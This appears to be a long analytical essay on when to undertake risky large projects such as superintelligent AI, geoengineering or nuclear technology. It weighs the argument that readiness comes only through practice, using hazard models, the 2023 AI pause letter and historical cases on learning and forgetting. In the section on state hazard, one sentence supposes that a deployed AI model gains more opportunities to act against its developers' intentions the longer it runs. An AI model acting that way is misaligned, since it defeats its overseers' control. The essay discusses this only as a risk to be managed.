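# Waiting Until Humanity Is Ready: Delay, Learning by Doing and the Timing of Risky Large Projects

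## What being ready means, and what a delay can change

Some large projects could bring great benefits but could also do irreversible harm. Examples include deliberately cooling the climate, releasing engineered organisms into the wild and building machines more capable than people. Arguments about such projects are often about timing. One common proposal is to postpone the project until humanity is ready. A common reply, the practice argument, is that readiness comes only through practice, so the wait would never end. Much of the recent formal work on whether to wait concerns artificial intelligence, but most of its concepts apply to any such project.

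Suppose a project would cure most serious diseases if it worked, but would carry a 20 percent risk of an irreversible catastrophe if people began it today. It might or might not be safer in ten years. Whether to wait depends on what would reduce the risk in the meantime, what else could go wrong during the delay, and how much risk is acceptable.

### The acceptable level

Humanity is ready for a project when its knowledge, skill and institutions reduce the project's risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level. Knowledge means understanding how the project works and how it can fail. Skill means the ability of the people who run it, and institutions include inspectors with the power to stop it. Measurement can't determine how much risk is acceptable, so engineers might agree that the risk is 20 percent and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

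The choice of standard can greatly change how much risk is acceptable. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) considers the launch of AI far beyond human ability and counts only the interests of people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If the launch went well and medicine then held everyone's mortality at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens expected life whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97 percent. If success gave people only 20 extra years, the comparison would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would drop to about 33 percent, so a project with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone would pass in both cases.

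A project may fail badly on a standard that also counts future generations, because a catastrophe would prevent them from existing too. On that standard, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk. Bostrom made this point in 2003 and sets it aside in the newer paper. The same project can therefore be ready by one standard and decades from ready by another, even when the technical facts are the same.

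Some proposals do set a numerical limit on risk. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave the example of capping existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent ruin) at 1 percent per AI company per month, with outside assessors judging the risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models AI regulation with a ceiling of about that size. Who should set such limits is a political question, which the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) leave to democratic deliberation in *Technology Speed Limits*, their study of how fast a regulator should let a risky technology grow.

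### Time, preparation and practice

Readiness can come from waiting, preparation or practice. Some knowledge arrives as time passes while the project's scale stays fixed, which Koh and Sanguanmoo call learning by waiting. Preparation is work meant to make the project safer without carrying it out, such as theory, simulation, drills and safety research. Practice is carrying out all or part of the project, and learning by doing is the knowledge or skill that people can gain only through practice.

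Bostrom compares the launch of superintelligence to risky heart surgery, which a patient might put off in the hope of a better surgeon. All three sources have a place in this comparison. New research may become available while the patient waits, or the surgeon may rehearse on a simulator. The surgeon may also improve by operating, but this patient benefits from that only if other patients go first, and there is no equivalent of those earlier patients for a project that humanity can attempt only once and only at full size.

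A delay provides only time, and people have to decide separately whether to use it for safety work. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) argues for restraint on the ground that safety progress takes time, and he adds that this would remain true even if AI systems did most of the safety research. According to Gan, nobody has measured how much a month of such research reduces risk. If the reduction is close to zero, even a delay filled with safety work achieves little.

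In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, information grows with the technology's scale and with time, but these two sources need not be independent. A side effect may appear only after the technology has run at a given scale for long enough. Ten years of a small field trial plus one week at full scale may therefore reveal less than ten years at full scale, and may miss the dangerous side effects.

### Finding out the danger and reducing it

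People can learn how dangerous a project is or how to make it less dangerous. These are easy to confuse because both are called "learning about the risks". In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how much risk a step in AI development involves, from safety progress, the ability to take that step safely.

The 20 percent project shows why the difference matters. Suppose the risk is 20 percent because people don't know whether the design is sound, and there is one chance in five that it contains a fatal flaw. A perfect test would move the estimate to 100 percent or to zero, but the average over the possible results would still be 20 percent, so the test would not make the design any safer. The test is useful only if people would cancel the project on finding a flaw, in which case they would lose its benefits one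 time in five but avoid the catastrophe.

Now suppose that the design is as good as anyone can currently make it, but each launch would still have a one in five chance of failing. No test can show in advance which launch will fail, so the danger falls only if the project itself changes, for example by adding stronger containment or a way to abort. Gan treats this protective knowledge as a stock that accumulates and scales the danger down, and measures it by how many times it halves the danger. Two halvings would reduce the danger in this example from 20 percent to 5 percent, and getting below 1 percent would require five halvings. A stricter standard for acceptable danger therefore requires more safety work, and usually a longer wait.

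Koh and Sanguanmoo model the two kinds of learning separately. In the main version of their model, the technology is either good or bad from the start, and doing and waiting change only what people believe about it. In an extension, a bad technology can become good over time as institutions and safety research catch up with it. They assume that the harms of a larger deployment are harder to mitigate, so this change happens no faster, and possibly more slowly, at larger scales. Waiting then has two separate benefits, better information about the technology and time for it to become good, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

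### Three claims about delay

People who object to waiting may mean that delay makes readiness impossible, that it makes readiness take longer to achieve, or that it makes existing readiness decay. These claims have different consequences, and support for one is often mistaken for support for another.

If delay makes readiness impossible, no amount of waiting brings the risk down to the acceptable level. Preparation might still lower it, say from 20 percent to 8, before people run out of things to try. People who insist on 5 percent would then wait forever, while people who would accept 10 could begin. So whether readiness is impossible without practice depends partly on the level of risk somebody has chosen to accept, and partly on how people learn.

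If delay only slows down the process of becoming ready, humanity will still become ready, but later. For example, ten years of preparation might achieve what four years of practice could. But the people practising would be running the dangerous project, or part of it, during those four years, so the comparison has to include the harm they might do while learning.

Another objection to delay is that readiness can decay. Experienced staff retire, test sites close, and a project that carried a 20 percent risk might carry 30 percent a decade later. This could justify an earlier start, but it could equally justify paying to keep the staff and the test sites. The project still gets safer if preparation adds more each year than forgetting removes. The full practice argument, that the wait would never end, requires that humanity cannot become ready while it waits. Examples of slow progress or lost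 skill are not enough to establish this.

### Hazard while waiting and while building

Dangers that build up over time can be measured with a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's example, a hazard rate of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because a catastrophe that happened in March cannot happen for the first time in April.

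A cumulative hazard H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so the example project's 20 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.22. A monthly cap of 0.01 is much less strict than it sounds, because a company that stayed at the cap would accumulate that much hazard in 22 months.

Background risk is the risk that people or civilisation face from other causes while the project is delayed. Bostrom notes that disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill 170,000 people a day. His simplest model gives everyone a constant hazard of death. With 40 years of expected life left, that hazard is one in forty a year, and the chance of dying during a ten-year wait is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22 percent. The model is crude because real mortality is low for the young and rises with age, but for many older people the background risk of a ten-year wait would be comparable to the risk of the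 project.

Humanity as a whole is much less likely to die out from natural causes in a given year than an individual is to die. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that puts the natural extinction risk below one in 870,000 a year, which is less than one in 87,000 over ten years. Weapons, engineered diseases and other human inventions add to this risk by a much less certain amount. Someone who counts only extinction therefore needs to show that human-made background risks are large in order to argue for hurrying, whereas someone who counts individual deaths already has a strong reason to hurry.

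The project can also create hazard while it is under way. State hazard grows with the time spent at a level of capability. Step hazard comes with each advance to a new level, however fast people make it. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and illustrates state hazard with asteroids, since one of a given size is more likely to strike the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. In AI, as Gan describes it, state hazard arises because a model has more opportunities to act against its developers' intentions the longer it stays in use. Training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows brings step hazard.

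Slowing down adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. In an invented example, the 20 percent project has ten stages, with a step hazard of 0.02 for each advance and a state hazard of 0.001 for each month the work lasts.

| Schedule | Step hazard | State hazard | Total | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten stages in 20 months | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 20% |
| Ten stages in 40 months | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 21% |
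| 40 months, with preparation that halves each step hazard | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 13% |

Doubling the schedule makes the project slightly more dangerous if nothing else changes. The slower schedule reduces the danger only if people use the extra months to make the steps safer.

Step hazard is assumed not to depend on speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state one condition for this, which is that the risk of each experiment must not depend on how many others are running at the same time. The assumption would also fail if a rushed team skipped checks, and then going slower would lower the risk directly. The effect of stopping also depends on the stage at which people stop. Before the project begins, it has no state hazard of its own, and the only downsides of waiting are background risk and lost benefits. A pause halfway through removes step hazard for as long as it lasts, but the state hazard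 of whatever people have already built continues. If they stop there for good and the state hazard never falls, a catastrophe is eventually certain in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, however small the hazard is.

### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023, is a real demand to wait. More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed it when Fortune (2023) reported on it a week later, and the total has since passed 31,000. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More generally, they wanted developers to build powerful systems "only once we are confident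 that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, with greater confidence required when the possible effects are larger.

In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the institute explained that it was not asking to stop all AI research or to withdraw systems already on the market. The pause would stop only practice above a certain scale, so practice with existing models could continue. Meanwhile, the signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to write shared safety protocols under outside audit, and policymakers to set up new regulators and fund safety research. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the economist Joshua Gans's work, treats the case for a pause as a case for learning about harms while it lasts. This leaves out much of what the signatories wanted the time for, which was to reduce those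 harms.

The signatories were less definite about the acceptable level of risk. Systems that followed the protocols were to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a courtroom standard with no numerical threshold. The signatories also did not spell out what should happen if the six months ended before there was enough confidence to proceed.

Development went on, and in June 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo judged that the call had been premature. They argued that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that continued scaling had taught people a great deal about the benefits and dangers. The lessons from scaling do support learning by doing. The absence of significant harm up to that date is weaker evidence, because a project with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe ends without one four times out of five.

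## The argument that readiness comes only through practice

The practice argument is much older than the debate about AI. In its classic statements, writers were answering people who wanted to withhold political freedom from others until they were fit for it.

### Kant and Macaulay

Immanuel Kant made this argument in a note to *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793). He objected to the claim, which even clever people made, that a nation fighting for civil liberty, a landowner's serfs, or mankind in matters of belief were "not yet ripe for freedom". He replied that on this assumption freedom would never arrive, because people can ripen to it only once they have it. He expected their first attempts to be crude, and usually to bring more pain and danger than they had faced under the orders and care of others.

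Kant accepted that circumstances might force rulers to postpone freedom, even for a very long time. He objected to rulers who treated their subjects as essentially unfit for freedom, because such rulers could postpone it forever. Part of his objection was moral, since he believed that God had created people for freedom and that rulers had no right to deny it. Nobody has a comparable right to an artificially cooled climate, so supporters of such a project can use Kant's point about how people learn, but they need a separate reason to think that the project should happen at all.

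The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay made the same argument in his essay on Milton (*Edinburgh Review*, August 1825), which defended Parliament's side in the English Civil War. Many politicians of his day thought it self-evident that no people should be free until they were fit to use their freedom. Macaulay compared them to the fool in an old story who would not go into the water until he had learned to swim. If people had to wait for liberty until they became wise and good in slavery, he wrote, "they may indeed wait forever".

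Macaulay also predicted that a newly free nation would behave worst at the start and learn to reason within a few years. He compared it to soldiers from a northern country who camp among vineyards. They get drunk at first, but after a few months of plenty they drink less than they did at home. He also compared it to a prisoner who leaves a dark cell and can't bear the daylight, and whose cure is to get used to the sun. The practice argument depends on an empirical claim like Macaulay's, because practice is useless if people don't improve.

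He blamed the people's unfitness on the government that had ruled them. It had suppressed free discussion and kept its subjects ignorant, and then it suffered from their ignorance. Waiting under such a government would not make anyone readier, because it would keep them ignorant. This part of his case doesn't apply well to technology. Engineers who delay building a reactor may lose some skills, but nobody is stopping them from studying reactors in the meantime.

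Macaulay thought that a revolution's violence was proportional to the oppression before it, so he took greater violence as stronger proof that the revolution had been necessary. By that reasoning, no outcome, however bad, could count against starting early. Later versions of the practice argument sometimes share this weakness. Anyone testing the argument fairly has to allow that some early attempts go so badly that people would have done better to wait.

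### The argument in steps

Let C stand for the competence that a project requires, including knowledge, skill and institutions. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The project is acceptably safe only once people have C.
2. People gain C only by carrying out the project or something close to it.
3. The rule of waiting forbids people to carry out the project, or anything close to it, until they have C.
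4. Therefore, under the rule of waiting, people never gain C and the project never begins.

The argument is valid if people lack C at the start and obey the rule. If they gained C on some date, they must have practised before then. But the rule forbids them to practise until they have C, so they can never gain it.

The argument leaves people with a choice between beginning unready and never beginning, so it doesn't by itself show that they should begin. Someone who thinks the project isn't worth the danger can accept every step of the argument and still abandon the project. A case for going ahead also needs the premises that never beginning would be worse than beginning unready, and that people can survive their early failures and learn from them.

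Kant and Macaulay could almost take for granted that never beginning would be worse than beginning unprepared, because never beginning meant permanent subjection. With a technology, people have to compare what they would lose without it to what they might lose by starting unprepared. If they could get most of the benefit in some safer way, they might lose little by never starting.

A simple calculation shows why it matters whether people survive their failures. In a hypothetical project, people need ten attempts to gain C, and each attempt has the same chance q of a failure that nobody survives. Their chance of ever gaining C is (1 − q)^10, which is about 90 percent if q is 1 percent, 60 percent if q is 5 percent, and 11 percent if q is 20 percent. If no failure is fatal, they always gain C, though they suffer some limited losses along the way.

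### Shallow water, simulators and parachutes

The argument depends on what counts as "something close to" the project. If only the full project counts, a rule of waiting forbids it, but people can often learn what they need in other ways. If small trials and partial versions also count, it is much more plausible that people need them in order to learn, but a sensible rule of waiting need not forbid them. The argument works only if both claims are true in the same sense of the phrase.

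Macaulay's fool, who refused to go into the water until he had learned to swim, was wrong to apply that rule to all water. People have to get wet to learn to swim, but shallow water is enough. A parent who keeps a child out of the deep end until the child can swim is also imposing a wait, and the child still learns.

Learning to swim in the shallow end is a pilot, a small-scale trial meant to teach something about the full project while limiting the loss if it fails. It works because it has good transfer. Transfer is the degree to which lessons from a small or early version hold for the full one, and floating and kicking are the same in one metre of water as in ten. But a swimming pool lacks the cold and currents of the sea, so a good pool swimmer may still be unready for it.

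Trainee surgeons practise on simulators, assist at operations and then operate under supervision. Every surgeon must eventually operate on a living patient for the first time, so practice is unavoidable. But an experienced surgeon can take over, so the team is ready even when the trainee is not, and the patient doesn't have to bear the full risk of the trainee's inexperience.

This protection is missing when an operation is new to everyone. *Perils, Part 6* (2010), a blog essay against the precautionary principle, points out that doctors learned about some blood groups only by giving transfusions. Such cases support the practice argument better than ordinary surgical training does, because the whole profession lacked the knowledge. But while a failed transfusion could kill the patient, it harmed only that one person, and other doctors could still use the lesson.

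The same writer complains that American regulators overreacted when a patient died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, and that they set the field back by years. If so, the delay harmed patients who needed the treatment, but a delay alone is not enough to support the practice argument. The writer suggests that regulators could have compromised by asking for more safeguards and better informed consent while the research went on.

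Beginners cannot work up to a full parachute jump through lower ones, because a lower jump leaves less time for the canopy to open and so can be more dangerous. Their first attempt therefore has to be full-scale. They can still be ready for it without having jumped before, because they can rehearse on the ground, carry a reserve parachute and jump strapped to an instructor. Only practice makes an expert parachutist, but a first jump can be acceptably safe without an expert's skill because the equipment and the instructor provide much of the necessary competence.

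Simulation can also prepare people for events they hope never to face. The political scientists Morone and Woodhouse note in *Averting Catastrophe* (1986) that pilots have very little time, few options and almost no margin for error in an emergency in the air. Pilots and air traffic controllers therefore train in simulated emergencies, and the nuclear industry was starting to train reactor operators in the same way. But a simulator's builders can include only what somebody already knows, so simulators are good for teaching existing skills and much less good for revealing dangers that nobody has yet discovered.

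### Whether democracy should wait for preconditions

Political scientists have continued the dispute that Kant and Macaulay took part in. Some analysts, worried by conflict in new democracies, recommend "sequencing", which means putting off democracy until a country has the rule of law and a working state. Carothers (2007) criticized this recommendation in *How Democracies Emerge*, and the *Journal of Democracy* published several replies that year.

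Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder defended sequencing in *The Sequencing “Fallacy”* (2007). They argued that countries starting to move from dictatorship towards elections are especially prone to civil and international war. Countries that already had a functioning bureaucracy and the beginnings of a sound legal system had often become democratic peacefully. They therefore recommended that, whenever possible, countries build institutions before holding mass competitive elections.

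If Mansfield and Snyder are right, the practice argument has two problems. A country can acquire some of the competence that democracy needs, such as an efficient civil service, before it holds competitive elections. Its early failures may also be wars, which would do great harm even if the country learned from them. Still, preparation alone may not make elections safe, since parties might have to learn by experience how to lose an election and leave office.

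Carothers doubted that the preparation would happen. He thought advocates of sequencing overestimate how willing and able autocrats are to lay the foundations for democracy, and how much the United States can influence the order in which other societies change. In *The Debate on “Sequencing”* (2007), a summary of the exchange, he described authoritarian rule as inherently at odds with building a democratic state. So even if preparation would work, a country might wait indefinitely because its rulers have no wish to prepare. This objection differs from the practice argument, which holds that the wait would be endless even if everyone were sincere.

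Preparation may also do harm. Francis Fukuyama, another contributor to the exchange, pointed to a tension between building a state, which is often violent, and creating liberal institutions. A ruler who builds a strong state by force may leave an efficient administration that is hard to turn into a free government.

As an alternative, Carothers proposed gradualism, in which countries with difficult conditions would introduce the main elements of political competition step by step, rather than adopting full democracy at once or postponing all of it. A country might, for instance, hold local elections before national ones. He meant this approach to take the risks of democratisation into account. Mansfield and Snyder accept an eventual move to democracy, and Carothers accepts that a sudden one can be dangerous. They disagree over whether some competition should come before strong institutions,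 and over who would build those institutions without it.

Sheri Berman, in *The Vain Hope for “Correct” Timing* (2007), defended early attempts more strongly. Western Europe's political development was full of false starts, failed liberalisations and temporary reversals, which she regarded as part of the route to later success. Her history supports the claim that countries can survive a failed attempt and do better later. But she studied a region where democracy eventually succeeded. An estimate of how often a failed start helps would also have to count the countries where it led to lasting dictatorship or renewed war.

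The record of former British colonies is more mixed. *Prone to Violence*, an essay in The National Interest, recounts that India and some West Indian islands remained almost continuously democratic, while Pakistan and Nigeria swung between chaotic elected governments and military rule. It attributes the failures partly to missing preconditions and partly to the methods imperial rulers used while democratic institutions were still being built. Years under outside rule therefore did not reliably make a country ready, which gives Macaulay some support, but the failures also show that practice alone was not reliable either.

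### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied the practice argument to technology. He contrasted trial and error with "trial without error", a rule under which nobody may introduce a technology until they have solved the problems it will create. If some of those problems can be discovered only by using the technology, the rule amounts to a permanent ban.

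Wildavsky thought people should accept small dangers to avoid or reduce large ones. Each trial can reveal risks nobody knew about, and each mistake gives people something to correct. People who run fewer trials make fewer mistakes but leave more of their errors undiscovered. A society that has dealt with many small failures should be better at handling an unexpected large one.

He also argued that precautions have risks of their own. According to a profile by Contemporary Thinkers, he warned that a ban on a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use may lead people to replace it with one they know much less about. Likewise, if regulators require everyone to follow the practice that currently seems safest, nobody can discover a safer one. He thought most improvements in medicine and product design had come from trial and error.

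Wildavsky's argument about wealth is less direct. Richer people can buy healthier food and see doctors more often, so an expensive safety rule may cause deaths by making people poorer. As the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* explains, he took this to mean that every regulation should save more people than it kills. This is a reason to consider the harm waiting can do, but it doesn't show that people can learn only by practice. It would apply equally to a project whose dangers were fully understood.

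Wildavsky framed the choice as anticipation or resilience. Anticipation means that a central authority tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage. Resilience means learning from errors and recovering in better shape. He usually preferred resilience, but he agreed that society should sometimes act to prevent large-scale harm.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania broke down. Within days Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, denied that the accident refuted his thesis that taking no risk is the highest risk of all. He wrote that mistakes and accidents show that risk is part of life. The low radiation exposure helped his case. Morone and Woodhouse report that people living within fifty miles received, on average, a dose of less than 1 percent of their annual background radiation. The accident was a financial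 disaster for the plant's owner, but it was also a useful and fairly harmless lesson. It is little evidence of whether people could have learned as comfortably from a worse one.

The main reply to Wildavsky is that trial and error depends on errors being limited. Morone and Woodhouse name two conditions under which it works well: the effects of errors must be mild enough to bear, and people must get feedback they can understand fairly soon after they act. They give several reasons why environmental risks often don't meet these conditions. A trial may affect the whole planet, so there is no unaffected region to help the rest recover. Some damage is irreversible, such as the extinction of a species that others depend on.

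Slow feedback can turn a modest error into a large one. Persuasive evidence that the insecticide DDT was harmful took about 25 years to accumulate, and evidence about lead and asbestos took even longer. People kept using these substances in the meantime, so the harm grew. Starting small gives little protection if use grows for decades before anyone notices the mistake.

Wildavsky answered the argument from catastrophe by complaining that some people let the smallest probability of irreversible disaster outweigh everything else, which would give them a reason to forbid almost anything. That is a fair criticism of those people, but the objection to relying on trial and error doesn't require giving a tiny risk unlimited weight. In the invented project with ten attempts, a 5 percent chance of fatal failure on each attempt added up to about a 40 percent chance that people would never gain competence.

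### Morone and Woodhouse's five strategies

Morone and Woodhouse asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite several close calls. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. They expected to find that regulators had managed the risks badly, but found a surprisingly intelligent process of five strategies, which no regulator had yet fully combined. They admit that luck may explain part of the record, and that some harm, such as slow-growing cancers, might not have appeared yet. Their study is therefore better evidence that regulators can use these strategies than that the strategies prevent catastrophe.

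Like Wildavsky, they believe that errors are inevitable with complex technologies. They conclude that people should protect against the potential hazard before relying on experience. Regulators can ban a technology, ban only its riskiest uses, or limit its scale. They can also contain an accident, as engineers hoped to do with the buildings around early nuclear reactors. When reactors grew so large that the building might not hold, designers upgraded the emergency cooling systems to keep a leak from becoming a meltdown. Building reactors far from cities can also reduce the damage from an accident. Containment is the best of these options where it is possible, but no one can contain a change in the atmosphere.

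It is hard to decide how strong the protection should be when nobody knows how bad the hazard is. Their advice is to **proceed cautiously**, which means preparing for the worst plausible case instead of the most likely one. It can also mean requiring the developer to show that a product is safe, rather than the government to show that it is dangerous. Caution can go too far to be practical. The Delaney Clause, an American law, forbade food makers to add any substance that causes cancer, however weakly. As instruments improved, chemists could find traces of questionable chemicals in virtually all foods, and regulators rarely applied the clause. That experience supports Wildavsky's complaint about trial without error, since people may ignore a standard that nothing can meet.

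They also want people to test the risks before experience reveals them. In the early 1950s, engineers feared that boiling water would make a reactor unstable. They let water boil in small experimental reactors, found that the fear was mistaken, and then designed full-size boiling-water reactors. The engineers learned something important about large reactors without first running one, which is a clear counterexample to the idea that people can learn only from the full project.

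Other dangers are much harder to test. Regulators could in principle melt down a large reactor in some remote place, but Morone and Woodhouse doubt that regulators would learn enough from it, because a meltdown can follow many courses and one test would show only one of them. Only about 2,000 of the more than 60,000 chemicals in use had been adequately tested for whether they cause cancer.

Morone and Woodhouse include trial and error in their scheme by advising regulators to learn from experience, but only as a supplement once protections are in place. After Three Mile Island, for example, regulators changed the rules for operator training, control panels and emergency procedures. Morone and Woodhouse nevertheless consider this the least developed of their five strategies, because regulators too often waited for something to go wrong. They would prefer regulators to decide in advance how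 to detect errors and respond to them, since regulators learn much less from experience without such preparation.

Regulators must also set priorities, since nobody can test or monitor everything. The Environmental Protection Agency chose which chemicals to examine first based on how much of each was produced, how many people encountered it and how closely it resembled known causes of cancer. Nuclear regulators set priorities less well, because they tended to move from one issue to the next in response to events and demanded so many design changes that it became hard to tell the important ones from the trivial ones.

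The five strategies work together. People begin with conservative protections and use tests and experience to reduce their uncertainty. They tighten the protections if the danger proves greater than they feared, or relax them if it proves smaller. Genetic engineering in the 1970s came closest to this pattern, though Morone and Woodhouse concede that it was the easiest of their cases, because researchers could contain the hazard and test it in a laboratory.

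This approach avoids the circularity in the practice argument by dividing readiness into parts. People can begin without knowing everything about the full project, but they need enough protection to survive the next trial, and they must learn from it before taking a much larger step.

When people can't wait to see whether one approach works, Morone and Woodhouse suggest trying several at once, as American scientists did when they needed enriched uranium for the atomic bomb. If many other things might have caused a result, they suggest running a pilot under partly controlled conditions. When errors would be catastrophic and feedback is unavailable, they admit that little is known about what to do, because trial and error is too dangerous and careful analysis requires information that people don't have. Simulation helps in some of these cases, such as in-flight emergencies, but only where people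 know enough to build a realistic simulator.

### When the argument holds

The practice argument is weaker the more people can learn without carrying out the full project. Whether it gives them a reason to begin also depends on what happens if they fail.

| What preparation and pilots teach | If failures are bearable and teach quickly | If a failure is catastrophic or its lessons come too late |
|---|---|---|
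| Enough to meet the accepted standard of safety | The argument fails, because people can become ready first | The argument fails, because people can become ready first |
| Part of what people need | The argument holds for the rest, which people may learn by expanding in steps | The argument holds for the rest, but gives no reason to go ahead |
| Almost nothing | The argument holds fully, and people should begin if never beginning would be worse | People can't become ready by waiting, and may not survive an attempt to become ready by practice |

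The right-hand column matters because people sometimes treat the impossibility of preparing as a reason to start. If people can learn only from the full project, and the first serious failure would end the learning, then the practice argument is correct that waiting will not make them ready, but starting is unlikely to do so either. Some people believe that superhuman AI would be like this, because there would be no second attempt after the first failure. They can accept that no amount of waiting would make people ready and still oppose going ahead.

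Most projects can change rows over time. A project can move up if simulators improve or if the lessons of a pilot carry over better to the full project. Its row also depends on how much risk people will accept. Suppose preparation can lower a project's risk of catastrophe only to 8 percent, and a safe pilot might then lower it to 4. For people who accept at most 5 percent, the practice argument fails only if their rule of waiting allows pilots. For people who accept at most 1 percent, even the pilot is not enough, and any further reduction would have to come from a better way of preparing or from the full project itself.

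## What past projects show about practice, forgetting and moratoria

The practice argument depends on how reliably practice builds competence and how fast competence fades without it. Records from an aircraft factory, weapons laboratories and nuclear power programmes give some evidence on both. In genetic engineering, asteroid deflection and solar geoengineering, people held back from something they thought dangerous, with very different results.

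### Forgetting how to build an airliner

Between 1970 and 1984 the American company Lockheed built 250 wide-bodied L-1011 TriStar airliners and recorded the labour that went into them. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, used these records to estimate how fast a company gains skill through practice and how fast it loses that skill.

Engineers had known since the 1930s that the labour needed for each plane falls by a roughly constant share, often about 20 percent, each time a factory doubles the total number it has built. At first Lockheed's labour per plane fell faster, by about 30 percent per doubling. Plane 112, built in the fifth year of production, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose again, even though Lockheed had more experience building the plane, and reached a second peak with plane 181, which the company finished in March 1980.

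Benkard checked several explanations. Workers went on strike in late 1977, around the time the hours began to rise, but production was already very slow and the second peak came more than two years later. Hours per plane peaked when output was high, whereas they should have peaked when output was lowest if Lockheed had simply kept idle workers on the payroll while orders were low. The records fitted much better once he assumed that experience fades.

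In his basic model, a company's experience E in any month is a fraction δ of its experience the month before, plus the number of planes q it finished in that earlier month:

E(t) = δ × E(t − 1) + q(t − 1)

If δ, the share of experience the company keeps each month, were 1, the company would forget nothing, and its experience, E, would equal the number of planes it had built. Benkard estimated δ at 0.96. At that rate, the company keeps 0.96^12, or 61 percent, of its initial experience after a year and loses half of it in about 17 months. The hours needed to build a plane are proportional to E^(−0.63), so doubling E cuts them by about 35 percent.

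These estimates suggest that after a year without production, the next plane would take roughly 36 percent more hours to build than it would have taken before the stop, and after two years roughly 85 percent more. Lockheed never stopped completely, so these figures extrapolate beyond the data. The model also implies that a company working at a steady pace eventually stops improving, because once its experience equals 25 months of output, it forgets as much each month as it learns.

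Lockheed's workers probably forgot some of what they had learned, but much of the lost know-how came from people leaving or changing jobs. The company laid workers off when orders fell and often could not rehire the same people. Under the union contract, senior workers could move into a vacant job, and a single vacancy could put as many as ten people in new positions. Benkard thought a company might slow the loss by avoiding layoffs. If so, the loss depends partly on whether managers are willing to pay to keep workers during a slump.

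The records also show how much experience carried over between designs. In 1978 Lockheed introduced a version with a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors, built in the same plants as the older versions. Only about 70 percent of experience with one design counted towards the other, and the first short plane took about 25 percent more hours to build than another plane of the older type would have. Benkard treats 70 percent as an upper limit on what would carry over to an entirely different aircraft. A resemblance between a small pilot and a large project is probably not enough reason to assume that most of the pilot's lessons will carry over.

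The L-1011 is good evidence that readiness can decay, but not that people need practice to become ready, because Lockheed built its first L-1011 without having built one before. Benkard measured hours of labour, and a plane that needs more of them is not necessarily less safe. He doubted that forgetting matters in every industry where people learn by doing. When he wrote, researchers had documented it only in aircraft, shipbuilding and service franchises, which all rely on a lot of labour and have high staff turnover.

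### What bomb designers can't write down

A weapons designer's loss of skill may go unnoticed until someone sets off a bomb, whereas a factory's shows up in its records. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) asked whether the ability to design nuclear weapons would fade if people stopped using it. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people can't fully put into words, equations or diagrams, such as how to ride a bicycle. The two sociologists interviewed dozens of current and retired staff from the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore. MacKenzie reprinted the study in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

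The designers relied on computer programs of up to a million lines, but the programs left out some of the physics. A prediction counted as "pretty good" if the energy of the explosion came within 25 percent of it. Designers therefore had to judge which parts of a program to trust, and they learned to do this from older colleagues and test results. New recruits needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to write a secret textbook on the subject but couldn't. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

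The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to the idea that documents are not enough to pass on a skill. Soviet scientists had a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and they decided to copy it. It still took them four years, slightly longer than the original had taken the Americans. They had to repeat the calculations and experiments, but they also had to create an industry to produce the plutonium, so missing skill does not explain the whole delay. Livermore, founded in 1952, could consult everything Los Alamos had written down. Its first two tests failed, one so badly that the tower holding the bomb was left standing, and its third, of a hydrogen bomb, produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. But Livermore had deliberately tried a new design instead of copying an old one.

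The same history is some evidence against the view that only full practice makes people ready. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could tell, every country that built a bomb succeeded in its first test. In 1944 and 1945 the Los Alamos team had rehearsed the hardest step, squeezing a ball of plutonium with explosives, by using inert metal in place of the plutonium. They photographed these trials with X-rays and very fast cameras, while a group of women did the arithmetic on mechanical calculators. This work gave the team a lot of partial practice without a nuclear explosion.

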